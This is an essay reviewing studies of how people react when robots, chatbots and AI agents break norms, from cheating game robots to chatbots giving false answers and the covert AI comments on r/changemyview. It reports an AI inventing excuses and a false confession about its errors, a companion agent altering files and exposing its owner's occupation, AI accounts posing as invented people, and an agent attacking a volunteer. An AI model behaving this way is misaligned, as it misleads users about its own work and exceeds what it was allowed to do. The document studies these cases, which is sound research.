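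Later research suggests that people do this work even with machines that don't converse. The people Lucy Suchman recorded using a Xerox copier treated the pauses between its instructions as meaningful, as they would a pause in talk. How far this goes is less clear. Martin Porcheron and colleagues argued in 2018 that people speak to voice assistants to enter input and get output, not really to converse. Andrei Korbut argued in 2023 that users in some settings do treat chatbots as conversational partners.

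### A robot that cheats at a children's game

In *No Fair!!* (2010), Elaine Short and colleagues studied a much plainer breach, cheating, by having people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. The robot played honestly with some players. With others it sometimes announced that it had won when it had lost, and with the rest it changed its hand gesture after seeing the player's, so that it won.

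Short and her colleagues counted the words that players spoke to the robot and surveyed them about it afterwards. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that players attributed more agency to the robot when it cheated, and more when it changed its gesture than when it only announced a false result. Short's team concluded that cheating implied a desire to win. *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) reports that players in both cheating groups also rated the game as less fair and honest. It describes the evidence on mental states more cautiously, as pointing towards greater attribution.

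The difference between the two kinds of cheating makes sense if players were looking for innocent explanations. A robot that announces the wrong result may have misread the player's hand, but it is harder to think of a fault that would make it change a losing gesture into a winning one.

The experiment tested whether players would treat the robot as bound by the rules. It didn't uncover a tacit norm of the game, because everyone already knows that changing your gesture late is against the rules. People who say that a robot cheated are treating it as a player in Garfinkel's sense. The number of words they say to it is weaker evidence of this, because people also talk to printers that jam.

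A 2015 follow-up by Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues addressed part of this problem. Their robot changed its gesture in four ways: to win, to lose, to turn a win into a tie, or to turn a loss into a tie. All four broke the same rule and must have looked about equally odd, but players were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in the other three cases. If players had only been reacting to a hand moving at the wrong moment, cheating to lose should have had the same effect. Litoiu and colleagues proposed that people have a mental "cheating detector" that evolved to protect them from exploitation. Yasuda and colleagues note the simpler possibility that people look for someone to blame when they lose.

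Yasuda and her colleagues then asked whether other breaches would have the same effect. Eighty people at Yale each played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot called Nao, which an operator controlled from outside the room. The first two times the robot lost in the middle ten rounds, it did one of four things: changed its gesture and declared victory, swore, told the player "you still suck at this game", or said it needed a second to stretch its hand and then opened and closed it. Stretching was the control, because it is unusual but breaks no norm.

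Players showed far more emotion at all three breaches than at the stretching. Those whom the robot swore at or insulted were mostly amused, while cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise. The researchers also worked out what share of each player's words fell in the two special rounds:

| What the robot did | Average share of the player's words spoken in those two rounds |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 35.5% |
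| Insulted the player | 15.1% |
| Swore | 10.1% |
| Stretched its hand | 6.5% |

Two rounds out of 30 are 6.7% of the game, so players who saw the robot stretch its hand spoke no more than usual. Cheating multiplied the figure by about five, though players varied greatly. After the game, the cheating group was also more likely than the control group to describe the robot as an agent, for instance as "full of tricks". The authors conclude that only cheating leaves a lasting impression of agency. Their data don't quite establish this, because the cheating group did not differ significantly from the swearing and insulting groups on that measure, and each group had only 20 people.

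The control also differs from the breaches in ways unrelated to norms. Cheating took a round from a player who had won it, while stretching took nothing from anyone. The robot also explained the stretching in advance but never explained why it swore or cheated. A better control might be a robot that stretched its hand without saying anything.

None of these experiments shows whether people would have reacted the same way to a human cheat. In an online study, Ullman and colleagues made that comparison using videos of the board game Battleship. A player called Kevin, either a man or a Nao robot, cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire and calling a hit a miss. Each of the 179 viewers who remained after exclusions saw Kevin play one game honestly and one dishonestly.

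On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the man fell from 5.38 when he was honest to 1.88 when he cheated. Trust in the robot fell almost as much, from 5.63 to 2.36. By this measure, people held the robot to the norm about as firmly as they held the man. The other ratings differed more. Cheating made the man seem slightly less intelligent and the robot slightly more intelligent. It also made the man's behaviour seem much more intentional (from 5.02 to 5.81), but the robot's only a little more (from 4.91 to 5.29). The authors suggest that people held the robot less accountable, though the difference between those two increases was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.09).

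Researchers later had people play in person, rather than watch a video, against either a cheating robot or a cheating human. The players reacted with hostility to the robot but not to the human. Unlike the Athens metro passengers who feared retaliation, a player can call a robot a cheat without risking a quarrel or embarrassing anybody, so the hostility doesn't show that players held robots to a stricter rule. Together with the Battleship ratings, it suggests that people may judge a machine and a person much alike but voice their disapproval only to the machine.

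### A car with nobody at the wheel

Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues studied the question on the street in *Ghost Driver* (2016). They built a costume that looked like a car seat and hid a driver inside it, so that the car appeared to people outside to have nobody at the wheel. The driver was trained to drive as an autonomous car would. In a study with 67 participants, they drove the car past a crosswalk and a traffic circle, filmed the people who met it, and gave them questionnaires afterwards.

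Pedestrians often rely on a glance or a wave from the driver, which they can't get from an empty seat. Yet most people who reported seeing no driver still managed the encounter smoothly, so the missing driver alone was not enough to disrupt the crossing. Pedestrians hesitated when the car drove badly, moving into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. They would presumably have hesitated at a human driver who did the same thing. Finding out whether the empty seat made them hesitate more would require repeating the manoeuvre with the driver in plain view.

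Jamy Li and colleagues used the method again in the Netherlands in 2020, with 130 pedestrians and an ordinary car for comparison. Groups looked at the car with the hidden driver for longer than people on their own did, while the reverse was true for the ordinary car. That looks to me more like curiosity than disapproval, since friends tend to point out strange things to one another.

In both studies, the car was unusual simply by being on the road, and for most of the time it was not made to break any rule. Andy Crabtree, who studies how people use computers, had argued in *Design in the Absence of Practice* (2004) that introducing an unfamiliar technology can count as a breaching experiment too. Ethnographers who advise designers usually start by watching how people already do something, which is impossible when a technology is so new that nobody has a way of using it yet. Crabtree proposed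 putting it into use anyway. People then have to work out how to fit it into what they normally do, and in doing so reveal what they take for granted.

Astrid Weiss and colleagues took up the idea to study whether people would accept robots in public places. In a field trial published in 2010, they used a robot called the Autonomous City Explorer, which had no map or satellite navigation and had to find its way by asking passers-by. People pointed in the right direction and marked the route on its touchscreen. The robot reached its destination, and the researchers judged acceptance to be high.

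Asking a stranger for directions is conventional, so the only unusual thing was that a robot was asking. This helps to show what people expect of a robot as such. But people who stopped to help may have done so because they had never met a talking robot, and might not stop once such robots were familiar. Novelty can make people more tolerant of a machine as well as more hostile to it.

This hardly matters for Crabtree's purpose, because a designer deploys the machine to learn how people cope with something unfamiliar. It matters more to someone looking for a particular norm, because a new machine changes many things at once. If passers-by frown at a delivery robot, they may dislike its speed, its place on the pavement, the company that owns it, or robots in general.

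### Novelty, malfunction or a broken norm

*Towards socially-competent and culturally-adaptive artificial agents* (Bassetti, Blanzieri and colleagues, 2023) gives robot designers a typology of disruptions that helps to sort these cases. Using a bartender as its running example, it distinguishes the functional order of an encounter, which gets the coffee made and paid for, from its expressive order, which concerns roles, relationships and respect. A customer who drops the sugar disrupts the functional order. She also disrupts the expressive order by looking clumsy, so she apologises and the bartender tells her not to worry.

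They list five functional disruptions, such as changing an order or leaving without paying, and seven social ones. Most of the machines' breaches fit somewhere on the list, though the authors did not apply it to these experiments:

| What the machine did | Closest kind of disruption | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LYRIC answered a hesitation with "I understand perfectly" | Breach of conversational norms | It only matches words |
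| The robot announced a win after losing | Speech error | It misread the player's hand |
| The robot changed its gesture to win | Breach of tacit norms, like jumping a queue | Its hand was slow |
| The robot insulted the player | Offence to someone's "face", or public self-image | Somebody programmed a joke |
| The robot stopped to stretch its hand | Functional process on hold | It had said it needed to |
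| The car moved into the crosswalk | Breach of norms about physical distance | It had not detected the pedestrian |

Cheating fits the list least well, because its nearest category covers tacit norms and the rules of rock-paper-scissors are not tacit.

For each disruption, Bassetti and colleagues also state whether people see it as intended, which often determines what happens next. Spilling coffee is seen as an accident, and an apology settles it. But if someone says something offensive without thinking, others treat it as deliberate, because suggesting that he had no control over what he said would insult him even more. This courtesy protects the speaker's face, and there is much less reason to extend it to a machine. A person has to answer for an insult, but when a robot insults someone, people may laugh, as they did at Yasuda's, or call technical support.

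People may also react to each other instead of to the machine. In one of the typology's examples, a bartender serves two strangers their lattes and calls them lovebirds, and the strangers laugh together or shake their heads. If the bartender were a robot, a record of what people said to it would not include these reactions.

The innocent explanations in the table are a serious problem for inferring norms. People can blame a machine's odd behaviour on a fault, much as the noughts-and-crosses players assumed a new game, but they can seldom explain each other's behaviour this way. Disappointment with a machine doesn't show that people think it broke a norm, either. In *Scammed by robots*, participants played a gambling game with one robot that shuffled the cards and another that gave advice. In the last round the adviser gave a false recommendation, and participants lost all their winnings.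 This one incident left them with a negative view of the adviser. The researchers wanted to know whether people would suspect the two robots of colluding, but a person might think equally badly of an adviser that was just incompetent.

A better test is to compare the machine with something that can only malfunction. Ackerman's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* describes a University of Washington experiment in which a robot wrongly told players that they had lost a game and would get no prize, then said it never made mistakes like that. Peter Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment with 40 students, and 65% held the robot morally accountable to some degree. The students blamed it less than they would have blamed a person but more than a vending machine. That is hard to explain if they saw only a fault, since vending machines also keep people's money. But the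 robot's claim that it never made such mistakes may account for some of the blame, since a vending machine makes no such claim.

Another approach is to vary the apparent cause of a failure. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, distinguish a robot's lack of ability from its lack of effort. We do the same with people, and forgive a waiter who can't carry four plates more readily than one who doesn't try. If people react the same way to both kinds of failure in a robot, they are probably responding to the bad result, but if they object mainly to the lack of effort, they expect the robot to try.

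Novelty is easier to deal with, because it wears off. Ullman and colleagues suggested that a cheating robot might seem clever partly because nobody expects a robot to cheat, and that repeated encounters could test this. The experiment by Yasuda and colleagues included a small test of this kind, since each robot repeated its behaviour once. The second time, the groups that the robot swore at or insulted differed much less in emotion from the control group, with the chi-squared statistic falling by about half in each case. For cheating, the statistic was 19.8 both times. Two occasions are very few, and the cheating group did not differ significantly from the swearing and insult groups on the second occasion. Still, we would expect this pattern if surprise explained much of the reaction to the swearing and rather less of the reaction to the cheating.

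Whether people find a machine's behaviour surprising also depends on its body. Norwegian SciTech News' *Can Pepper the robot be a good playmate* (2026) describes an experiment in which people competed with Pepper, a humanoid robot, at throwing paper balls into a bin. Heads, eyes and hands make such robots easier to relate to, but they can also lead people to expect human behaviour. A norm that players enforce against Pepper may not apply to a delivery robot that looks like a cool box on wheels, even if both robots do the same thing.

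Experimenters can also keep the machine's behaviour the same and change what people expect of it. Suppose a robot helps one of two players more than the other, after promising to help both equally. Without that promise, people might not object to the same behaviour. The robot is equally new and equally likely to be faulty in both cases, so any extra objection must come from the expectation. The drawback is that the promise makes the norm explicit, while a researcher studying tacit norms needs one that nobody has stated.

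Familiarity won't get rid of the suspicion of malfunction in the same way. Someone who sees driverless taxis every day will stop staring at them, but may still blame a badly timed start on a bad sensor. People's words can help distinguish an accusation, such as "you cheated", from a suspected malfunction, such as "I think it's stuck". But a person can suspect a malfunction and still blame someone for it. A pedestrian who decides that a car's sensors are faulty may be furious with the company that put it on the road, and the norm she is enforcing then applies to the company.

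## How people correct and penalise language models

Researchers programmed the robots to cheat at games, but language models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence without being programmed to. Some people who notice correct the model, while others restrict what it can do or leave. Researchers have also had people play games for money against a model, or asked them how a model ought to play. What people do to a model doesn't always match what they say is proper, so it matters which of the two a study recorded.

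### Telling a chatbot that it is wrong

*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis from Radboud University, applies conversation analysis to users who had noticed that a chatbot's answer was false. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and April 2024. From 990,372 conversations, Erdal kept the 97,729 that were in English, had at least six turns, and contained no computer code and little abuse. Erdal then searched these for users who objected with words like "no" or "wrong", and for chatbots that apologised twice in a row. This produced 24 conversations in which a user pursued an error over several turns, and the thesis analyses six of them closely.

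The users held the chatbot to account in four ways. The most direct was to contradict it, sometimes gently ("isn't it 8758 not 11195?", about an asteroid's catalogue number) and sometimes flatly ("that is incorrect"). Another was to ask for something they already knew, as a teacher does. One user had opened a passage of the Greek writer Pausanias on a website and found that it didn't contain the lines the chatbot had quoted. The user then asked for the full text, got the same invented lines with more added, and left. Users also suggested a reason for the error and asked the chatbot to confirm it, as in "did you hallucinate?" Finally, some complained.

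The complaint in the thesis's title comes from a conversation about a laptop. The user asked for a link to the manufacturer's driver page, and the chatbot gave one. The user reported that the page could not be found and added, "I think that link is wrong." The chatbot apologised and gave another link, which it described as correct. The user said that this was wrong too and suggested trying the company's Japanese site. The chatbot apologised again and gave a third dead link. The user then stopped asking for corrections and told the chatbot that a robot was supposed to make life easier. The chatbot apologised again and said that the link might have changed since it last checked.

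The language model's explanation has the form of an excuse in Scott and Lyman's sense, but it describes an event that did not happen, because the model had never checked any link. The user had called the model both "a robot" and "mister". Erdal found the same mixture elsewhere, with people treating the chatbot partly as a broken tool and partly as someone who could answer for what it had done.

### What repeated apologies do

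Unlike most apologies between people, the chatbots' apologies were no sign that they had understood what went wrong. One user asked for a paragraph about Nancy B., a Canadian patient who won the right to refuse the treatment that was keeping her alive. The chatbot wrote about a 17-year-old girl whose parents had refused blood transfusions on her behalf. When the user objected that the case was about the right to withdraw care, the chatbot apologised, agreed, and described a woman in a vegetative state whose husband wanted her feeding tube removed. The user replied that Nancy B. had made the choice herself. The chatbot apologised again, said that the user was correct, and wrongly described her as being in a coma.

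The user then gave up on short corrections and pasted 175 words from a published account, which the chatbot paraphrased accurately. But its next paragraph included a family quarrel that the pasted text had ruled out. This time the user didn't object and only asked for a version without the family. An observer who saw only that last request could easily miss that it was a correction.

Erdal compares this with an experiment by Pütz and Esposito, who asked a language model whether 9791 is a prime number. It said no. When asked if it was sure, it apologised, claimed to have re-evaluated the question and correctly said yes. When asked again, it apologised and went back to no. The challenge alone was enough to make it apologise and reverse its answer, whether or not that answer was right. Pütz and Esposito call this "repair without understanding".

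Each empty apology also left the user with fewer ways to correct the chatbot. One user quoted a hymn, and the chatbot gave the wrong title. The user said twice that the answer was wrong without giving the right one, and each time the chatbot apologised and guessed again. The user finally typed the title in capitals. The chatbot apologised for the confusion and denied that the lyrics came from that hymn.

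Apologies can even change what the breach was. In another conversation, the user began by pasting in a long prompt that told the chatbot, among other things, to make up answers it didn't know. The chatbot later supplied a series of dead download links, and the user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" It replied, "You got me there!" and apologised for misleading the user, who called this a "dick move" and left. Until then the links could have been mistakes, but now the chatbot had confessed to deception. Erdal calls this performative accountability, meaning that the model produces whatever kind of account the user's question implies. An evaluator who records an angry reply may therefore be recording a reaction to what the model said about its error, and only indirectly to the error.

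These conversations are good evidence of how people behave, since nobody arranged them and the users were trying to get something done. They show that some people expect a chatbot to be right, to take in a correction and to explain itself. They also suggest that people feel they owe less courtesy to a chatbot than to a person. Erdal cites earlier research which found that people almost always soften their corrections of one another, whereas several of these users wrote little more than "wrong", and some left without replying. But the thesis has no matching conversations with human helpers, so the comparison is rough.

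The 24 conversations also can't show how common any of this is. Nineteen of them came from a search for repeated apologies, so these were bound to be frequent. Anyone who left after the first false answer is missing, because their conversation would have been too short. As in the Athens metro, most people may well have said nothing.

### When a companion lets someone down

Quitting a chatbot is harder for people who have built one to live with than for people who use one for an hour. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified "agentic AI companions". Such a companion keeps a memory between conversations, activates on a timer, can send the first message and can use tools such as email. Nine of the women described theirs as a romantic partner.

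When something went wrong, some of the women treated it as trouble in the relationship. One was hurt when her companion failed to understand or remember her, though she knew these were engineering problems. "He himself isn't like that," she said. She told the companion she was hurt, and they discussed how to change the design so that it wouldn't happen again. Blaming the engineering looks like a way of normalising the breach, and it seems to have protected her opinion of her partner, though she was still hurt. Another woman said unresolved bugs affected her mood a little but not the relationship.

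Others changed what the companion was able to do. One companion altered files on its owner's computer and broke its own messaging connection, so she gave it read-only access. This is an unusual sanction because it mainly makes the breach impossible rather than deterring it. People can seldom do this to a friend or colleague, so an evaluator who looks only for rebukes could miss a reaction peculiar to machines. In another case, a companion revealed its owner's occupation in a forum post. She asked it to delete and revise the post but generally still let it write what it liked.

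Two of the women withdrew. One spent a long time trying to find out why her companion kept choosing the wrong tools, then lost patience and began talking less to Claude and more to GPT. The other felt that her companion no longer interpreted its memories or expressed itself in the way she knew, and she suspected that the underlying model had changed. She tried fixing the code and lowering her expectations, and eventually put the system aside for a while. Neither seems to have been punishing anyone, but a record of falling use would look the same if they had been.

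These findings come from interviews, so they show how the women remember and explain their reactions rather than what an observer would have seen. Feng and colleagues recruited the women through a single social media platform and did not check what they said against the systems they used. People who have spent months building a partner are also presumably more willing than most to forgive it.

In the same paper, the researchers examined the code and prompts of twelve open-source agents and components, including how some of them handle a user's refusal. If the user declines a game, the companion N.E.K.O waits longer before suggesting another. The assistant Leon uses a language model to judge whether a reply was a refusal and, if it was, makes similar suggestions less often. GAIA, another assistant, only has an instruction in its prompt not to repeat an offer that the user has declined. The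 companion Miru records the user's responses to its earlier messages in its notes on the relationship, and the researchers found no code that would show the user those notes.

They read the code without running it, so they can't say how well any of this works. But the differences matter when testing whether an agent learns from correction. All four agents might fall silent after a "no", and an evaluator who stopped watching then would give them all the same score. Yet one of them may only be waiting for a timer to run out.

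### What people say a machine should do with money

Economists often study fairness with two games. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing in the dictator game and accept any positive offer in the ultimatum game. In practice, people often share, and they often reject low offers, even though they lose money by penalising the proposer this way.

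Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked whether people apply the same norms when a player hands the decision to a language model. They ran two experiments with nationally representative samples. In the first, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated all eleven ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half that the person had delegated the choice to a model. In the second, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in the ultimatum game. Either both players were people, a model made the offer, or a model decided whether to accept it.

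Participants in these experiments judged each act on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", which the researchers scored as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. Under a method devised by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, participants earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen item matched the most common answer in their group. This gave them a reason to report what they thought others considered proper, even if they privately disagreed. Their answers are close to what Bicchieri calls normative expectations, but they are still stated judgements, since nobody received or rejected an offer.

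People gave an equal split the highest rating whether a person or a model had chosen it, so by that measure the norm was the same for both. The ratings of individual acts did differ between the two, and some of the differences appear below. A negative number means that people rated the act as less appropriate when a model made the split or offer.

| Amount offered, out of 10 | Making this split (dictator game) | Rejecting this offer (ultimatum game) |
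|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 (not significant) |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| 8 | −0.06 (not significant) | +0.15 |
| 10 | +0.07 (not significant) | +0.17 |

In the dictator game, people rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when a model chose them. Even the largest difference is only about a third of a step on the rating scale, where one step is two thirds of a point.

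Niszczota and Antoniou emphasise that people disapprove of machines making ungenerous splits, and ratings fell further for splits that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient. But the rating for the equal split fell about as much as the rating for the £4 split, and twice as much as the rating for giving nothing. Since an equal split isn't stingy, much of the disapproval seems to be about letting a machine decide at all. The comparison isn't perfect, because people already disapprove of a dictator who gives nothing, which leaves less room for that rating to fall. Still, a researcher who had asked only about stingy splits would have concluded that people hold machines to a stricter standard of generosity, and the equal split, which serves as a compliant control, makes that conclusion doubtful.

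In the ultimatum game, people found it no more acceptable to reject a low offer from a model than from a person, but they did find it more acceptable to reject a generous offer from a model. The researchers had not expected this, and they suggest that people think a model shouldn't give away the money of the person it is acting for. That explanation seems reasonable, though some participants may have thought an offer of 8 out of 10 was a malfunction.

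They had also predicted that people would object to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf, because we expect tools to serve people, not punish them. But they found no significant difference overall between a model's rejections and a person's. So people may accept an AI agent that enforces a norm in a case like this, where it acts for someone who has asked it to. It is unclear whether they would also accept one that scolds them on its own initiative.

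### What people do when money is at stake

In real games, people's behaviour differs from the norms stated in the survey, for both low and generous offers. In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (2025), Borthakur, Diep and Plaks had people play 21 rounds of the ultimatum game and found that they rejected disadvantageous offers more often from an AI than from a human. According to Niszczota and Antoniou's account of the results, players rejected generous offers less often when they came from the AI. The survey participants had thought it equally acceptable to reject low offers from either, and more acceptable to reject generous ones if they came from a machine.

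One possible reason is that the players had 21 rounds in which to get annoyed, while the survey described a single offer. Rejecting a machine's offer may also feel easier if it doesn't obviously leave anyone without money. And a player offered 8 out of 10 has a good reason to accept, whatever he thinks of machines that give money away.

The type of machine may matter too. In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that people reacted more strongly to low offers from a person than from a computer, perhaps because a computer's offer was less insulting. This is the opposite of the 2025 result. The opponent in the later game was an AI, and people may attribute more of a mind to it than they did to a computer in 2003, though the experiments also differed in other ways. If that explanation is right, a measurement of how people react to AI agents could go out of date even if the norm about fair offers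 stays the same.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran a larger online experiment with 3,552 people and several two-player games. People were less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative when ChatGPT took over the other player's decision. This change can't be a reaction to bad behaviour alone, because it also appeared in people's initial decisions about how to treat the other player.

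A simple model, which Niszczota and Antoniou take from earlier work by Fehr and Schurtenberger, helps to show what such results leave open. Let *x* be the money a player earns, *c* how cooperatively she acts, and *n* the level of cooperation that the norm requires. If she falls short of the norm, her satisfaction is

*u* = *x* − *γ*(*n* − *c*)²

where *γ* measures how much she minds breaking it. If she meets the norm, the second term disappears and *u* is just *x*. Someone who cooperates less with a machine may think that less cooperation is required (a lower *n*), or may accept the same norm and feel less bad about breaking it (a lower *γ*). Her behaviour alone doesn't distinguish the two.

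Unfair treatment by an AI can also change how people respond to unfairness by other people. *AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments with 2,425 participants in total, in which some received an unfair share of money from an AI and others from a person. Those treated unfairly by the AI were later less likely than those treated unfairly by a person to pay to punish an unfair human in an unrelated decision. Two of the experiments support the explanation that people blame an AI less and so have less desire to see injustice punished. A study that recorded only what people did to the AI would not have detected this effect.

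### Punishing the person who took the advice

Often, people can punish only the person who used the model. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) notes that people think poorly of language model users, but that this doesn't show whether they will pay to act on that opinion. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, measured punishment that cost money, but for selfish behaviour, not for using AI as such.

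In their experiment, decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset programme. Before choosing, some read advice from a person or from GPT-4 to either be selfish or share. A separate group of 633 Americans then judged these choices. Each evaluator had 70 points, worth £2.80, and for every decision could spend up to 20 to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent. The researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of the evaluators according to one of their decisions, so any decision could affect their pay.

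Evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points on punishing selfish people who had received no advice. They spent less on those who had followed selfish advice and more on those who had ignored advice to share:

| Advice before the selfish choice | Written by a person | Written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 points | 4.33 points |
| Share | 6.21 points | 6.03 points |

The advice worked as a partial excuse, and it worked equally well whether or not a human had written it. The researchers had predicted a difference. The experiment was large enough to make the null result informative. After selfish advice, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two sources ran from about −0.34 to 0.30 points on a 20-point scale.

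The same evaluators also said how responsible they held the decision-maker and the adviser. They held selfish people more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a person's, but didn't punish them more. Anyone who had asked only about responsibility would have concluded that "the AI told me to" is a weaker excuse than "a friend told me to", but the punishments suggest that the two excuses are equally good.

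Leib and colleagues told the evaluators what the advice encouraged but did not show them the text. In ordinary life people could often read the advice, and clumsy or manipulative wording might change how they divide the blame. Evaluators also could not fine the adviser, human or machine, so the experiment shows how people blame the user but not what they would do to the model if they could penalise it.

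### Different norms for people and machines

These studies make it risky to assume that a reaction to an AI agent is a reaction to what the agent did. Suppose an agent replies to everyone on a long email thread instead of one person, and a colleague writes back angrily. She may be enforcing the convention about replying to all, as she would against anybody. Or she may think that a machine has no business writing to her, or be angry with whoever deployed the agent, much as the evaluators in the advice experiment could fine only the person. Comparing reactions to the agent with reactions to a human who did the same thing would help to separate these explanations.

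Two differences can also cancel out. If people expect more of a machine but blame it less, their rebukes could look like the ones they give each other, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the same norms apply to machines and people.

The users who wrote a bare "wrong" to a chatbot, like the players who were hostile to a cheating robot, may have been applying the same rule they apply to people, but less tactfully. Asking people what is proper would help, since they have less need to be tactful when the offender isn't there. But their answers may not match what they do, as in the ultimatum games.

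### Looking for violations without a reaction

Another way around the problem is to do without reactions. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing written list of norms and uses language models to check whether a chatbot's answers violate any of them.

They first sort the norms along six dimensions: the culture, the situation, who is interacting, whether the norm governs behaviour, belief or language, whether it describes what people do or prescribes what they should do, and whether law or informal pressure sustains it. The third dimension matters most here because it separates norms between people from norms between a person and an AI. A rule about tipping waiters applies only between people, but a Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited also applies between a person and an AI. A chatbot can therefore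 violate norms by encouraging its user to offend other people or by offending the user directly.

The test then has four steps:

1. For each norm, the researchers generate 40 prompts. These combine four things a user might want, such as a recommendation or an explanation, with five scenarios, and each prompt exists in a version that names the country and one that doesn't. In some scenarios the user challenges the norm or nudges the chatbot to break it, and in one, which acts as a control, the norm is irrelevant.
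2. The chatbot under test answers each prompt.
3. An LLM judge, which is a language model used to label text, picks out the norms on the list that are relevant to the prompt.
4. A second LLM judge decides whether the answer violates them.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on three models, using an existing set of norms from many countries. Gemini 2 Flash violated norms in 16% to 23% of cases, depending on the type of norm and whether the prompt named the country. The range was 11% to 15% for GPT-4o and 4% to 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three violated norms from countries such as the United States and Sweden less often than norms from China or South Korea. Cheng and colleagues offer these figures only as a demonstration, and they had not yet compared the judges' verdicts with those of human experts. Newer models have since replaced all three.

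Unlike breaching, the method doesn't annoy anyone, and it can cover thousands of conversations in the time it takes to stage one breach. It can also catch violations that people would notice but not object to because they are timid, busy or fond of the model.

But the method can find only norms that someone has already stated and put on the list, so it would never have discovered that the mug was Martin's. The list is also weakest on norms between people and AI, which an evaluator of AI agents needs most. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that existing collections contain mostly norms between people, so their human-AI norms are largely human norms that seemed likely to carry over. The money games give some reason to doubt that these norms carry over unchanged. A list of human manners would not suggest that a generous offer could become less acceptable because a machine made it.

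The judge's verdict is a kind of stated judgement made by a machine. If the judge and the chatbot were trained on similar text, they may miss the same norms, and the judge may then pass answers that would offend a user in Seoul. Users' reactions can help reveal these missed norms. When users repeatedly snap at an assistant for something that isn't on any list, a researcher can work out the rule, write it down and have the judge check for it.

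## Two AI breaches in online communities: r/changemyview and Matplotlib

In 2025 and 2026, two online communities worked out rules of this kind after an AI upset them. A University of Zurich team had posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview without telling its members, and an AI agent had published an attack on a Matplotlib volunteer who rejected its code. Nobody arranged either event to study norms, but the people affected wrote long responses stating several expectations they had not needed to state before.

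### Four months of undisclosed comments

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue them out of it. Anyone who succeeds receives a "delta", the forum's mark for a changed mind. Ho (2025) put the membership at 3.8 million. The forum's rules forbid bots and undisclosed AI-generated comments.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments that the Zurich team posted from 33 accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, the team's system generated sixteen possible replies, had a language model choose the best, and published it after a random delay. In one condition, the system also received another language model's guesses at the gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning of the person it was answering, based on that person's earlier posts.

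Some of the comments were innocuous, such as one defending the seasoning of Costco's chicken. In others, the AI posed as invented people. In *META*, the announcement of the study to members, the CMV Mod Team (2025) listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some identity for the speaker.

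Members argued with these accounts as they would with anyone, and awarded them deltas. Their calm isn't evidence about their norms, because they couldn't tell that anyone had broken one. Garfinkel's students broke conventions in plain view, but these members could react only after someone told them what was going on.

The researchers had already finished the study when they told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, so the later outcry did not stop it, contrary to some summaries. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. They apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify this, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, waited for the university to answer, and told the members about the study on 26 April.

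The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. But according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study. It also told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, prepared formal legal demands. The draft paper was taken down.

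These sanctions all targeted the researchers and their accounts. The team used models from three companies, but neither the moderators nor Reddit seem to have held the models or their makers responsible. The reaction is therefore evidence of what people expect from anyone who deploys an AI among them.

### The expectations behind the written rule

The written rule can't explain all of the anger. The comment about chicken broke it as much as the comment by the supposed rape survivor did, yet four of the moderators' five examples were invented identities. This suggests that users expect people who argue from experience to have had that experience. On a forum where strangers try to change one another's minds, "this happened to me" is evidence that readers can seldom check. Garfinkel's students breached much the same expectation when they acted on distrust.

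The moderators also said that posters had invited arguments but had not agreed to let a machine search their history for traits to use on them. They expected researchers to ask the community first, though they said they would have refused permission. The researchers argued that the bot "did little harm". The CMV Mod Team replied that such experiments affect communities as well as individuals, and it wanted the results to stay unpublished to discourage other researchers from doing the same.

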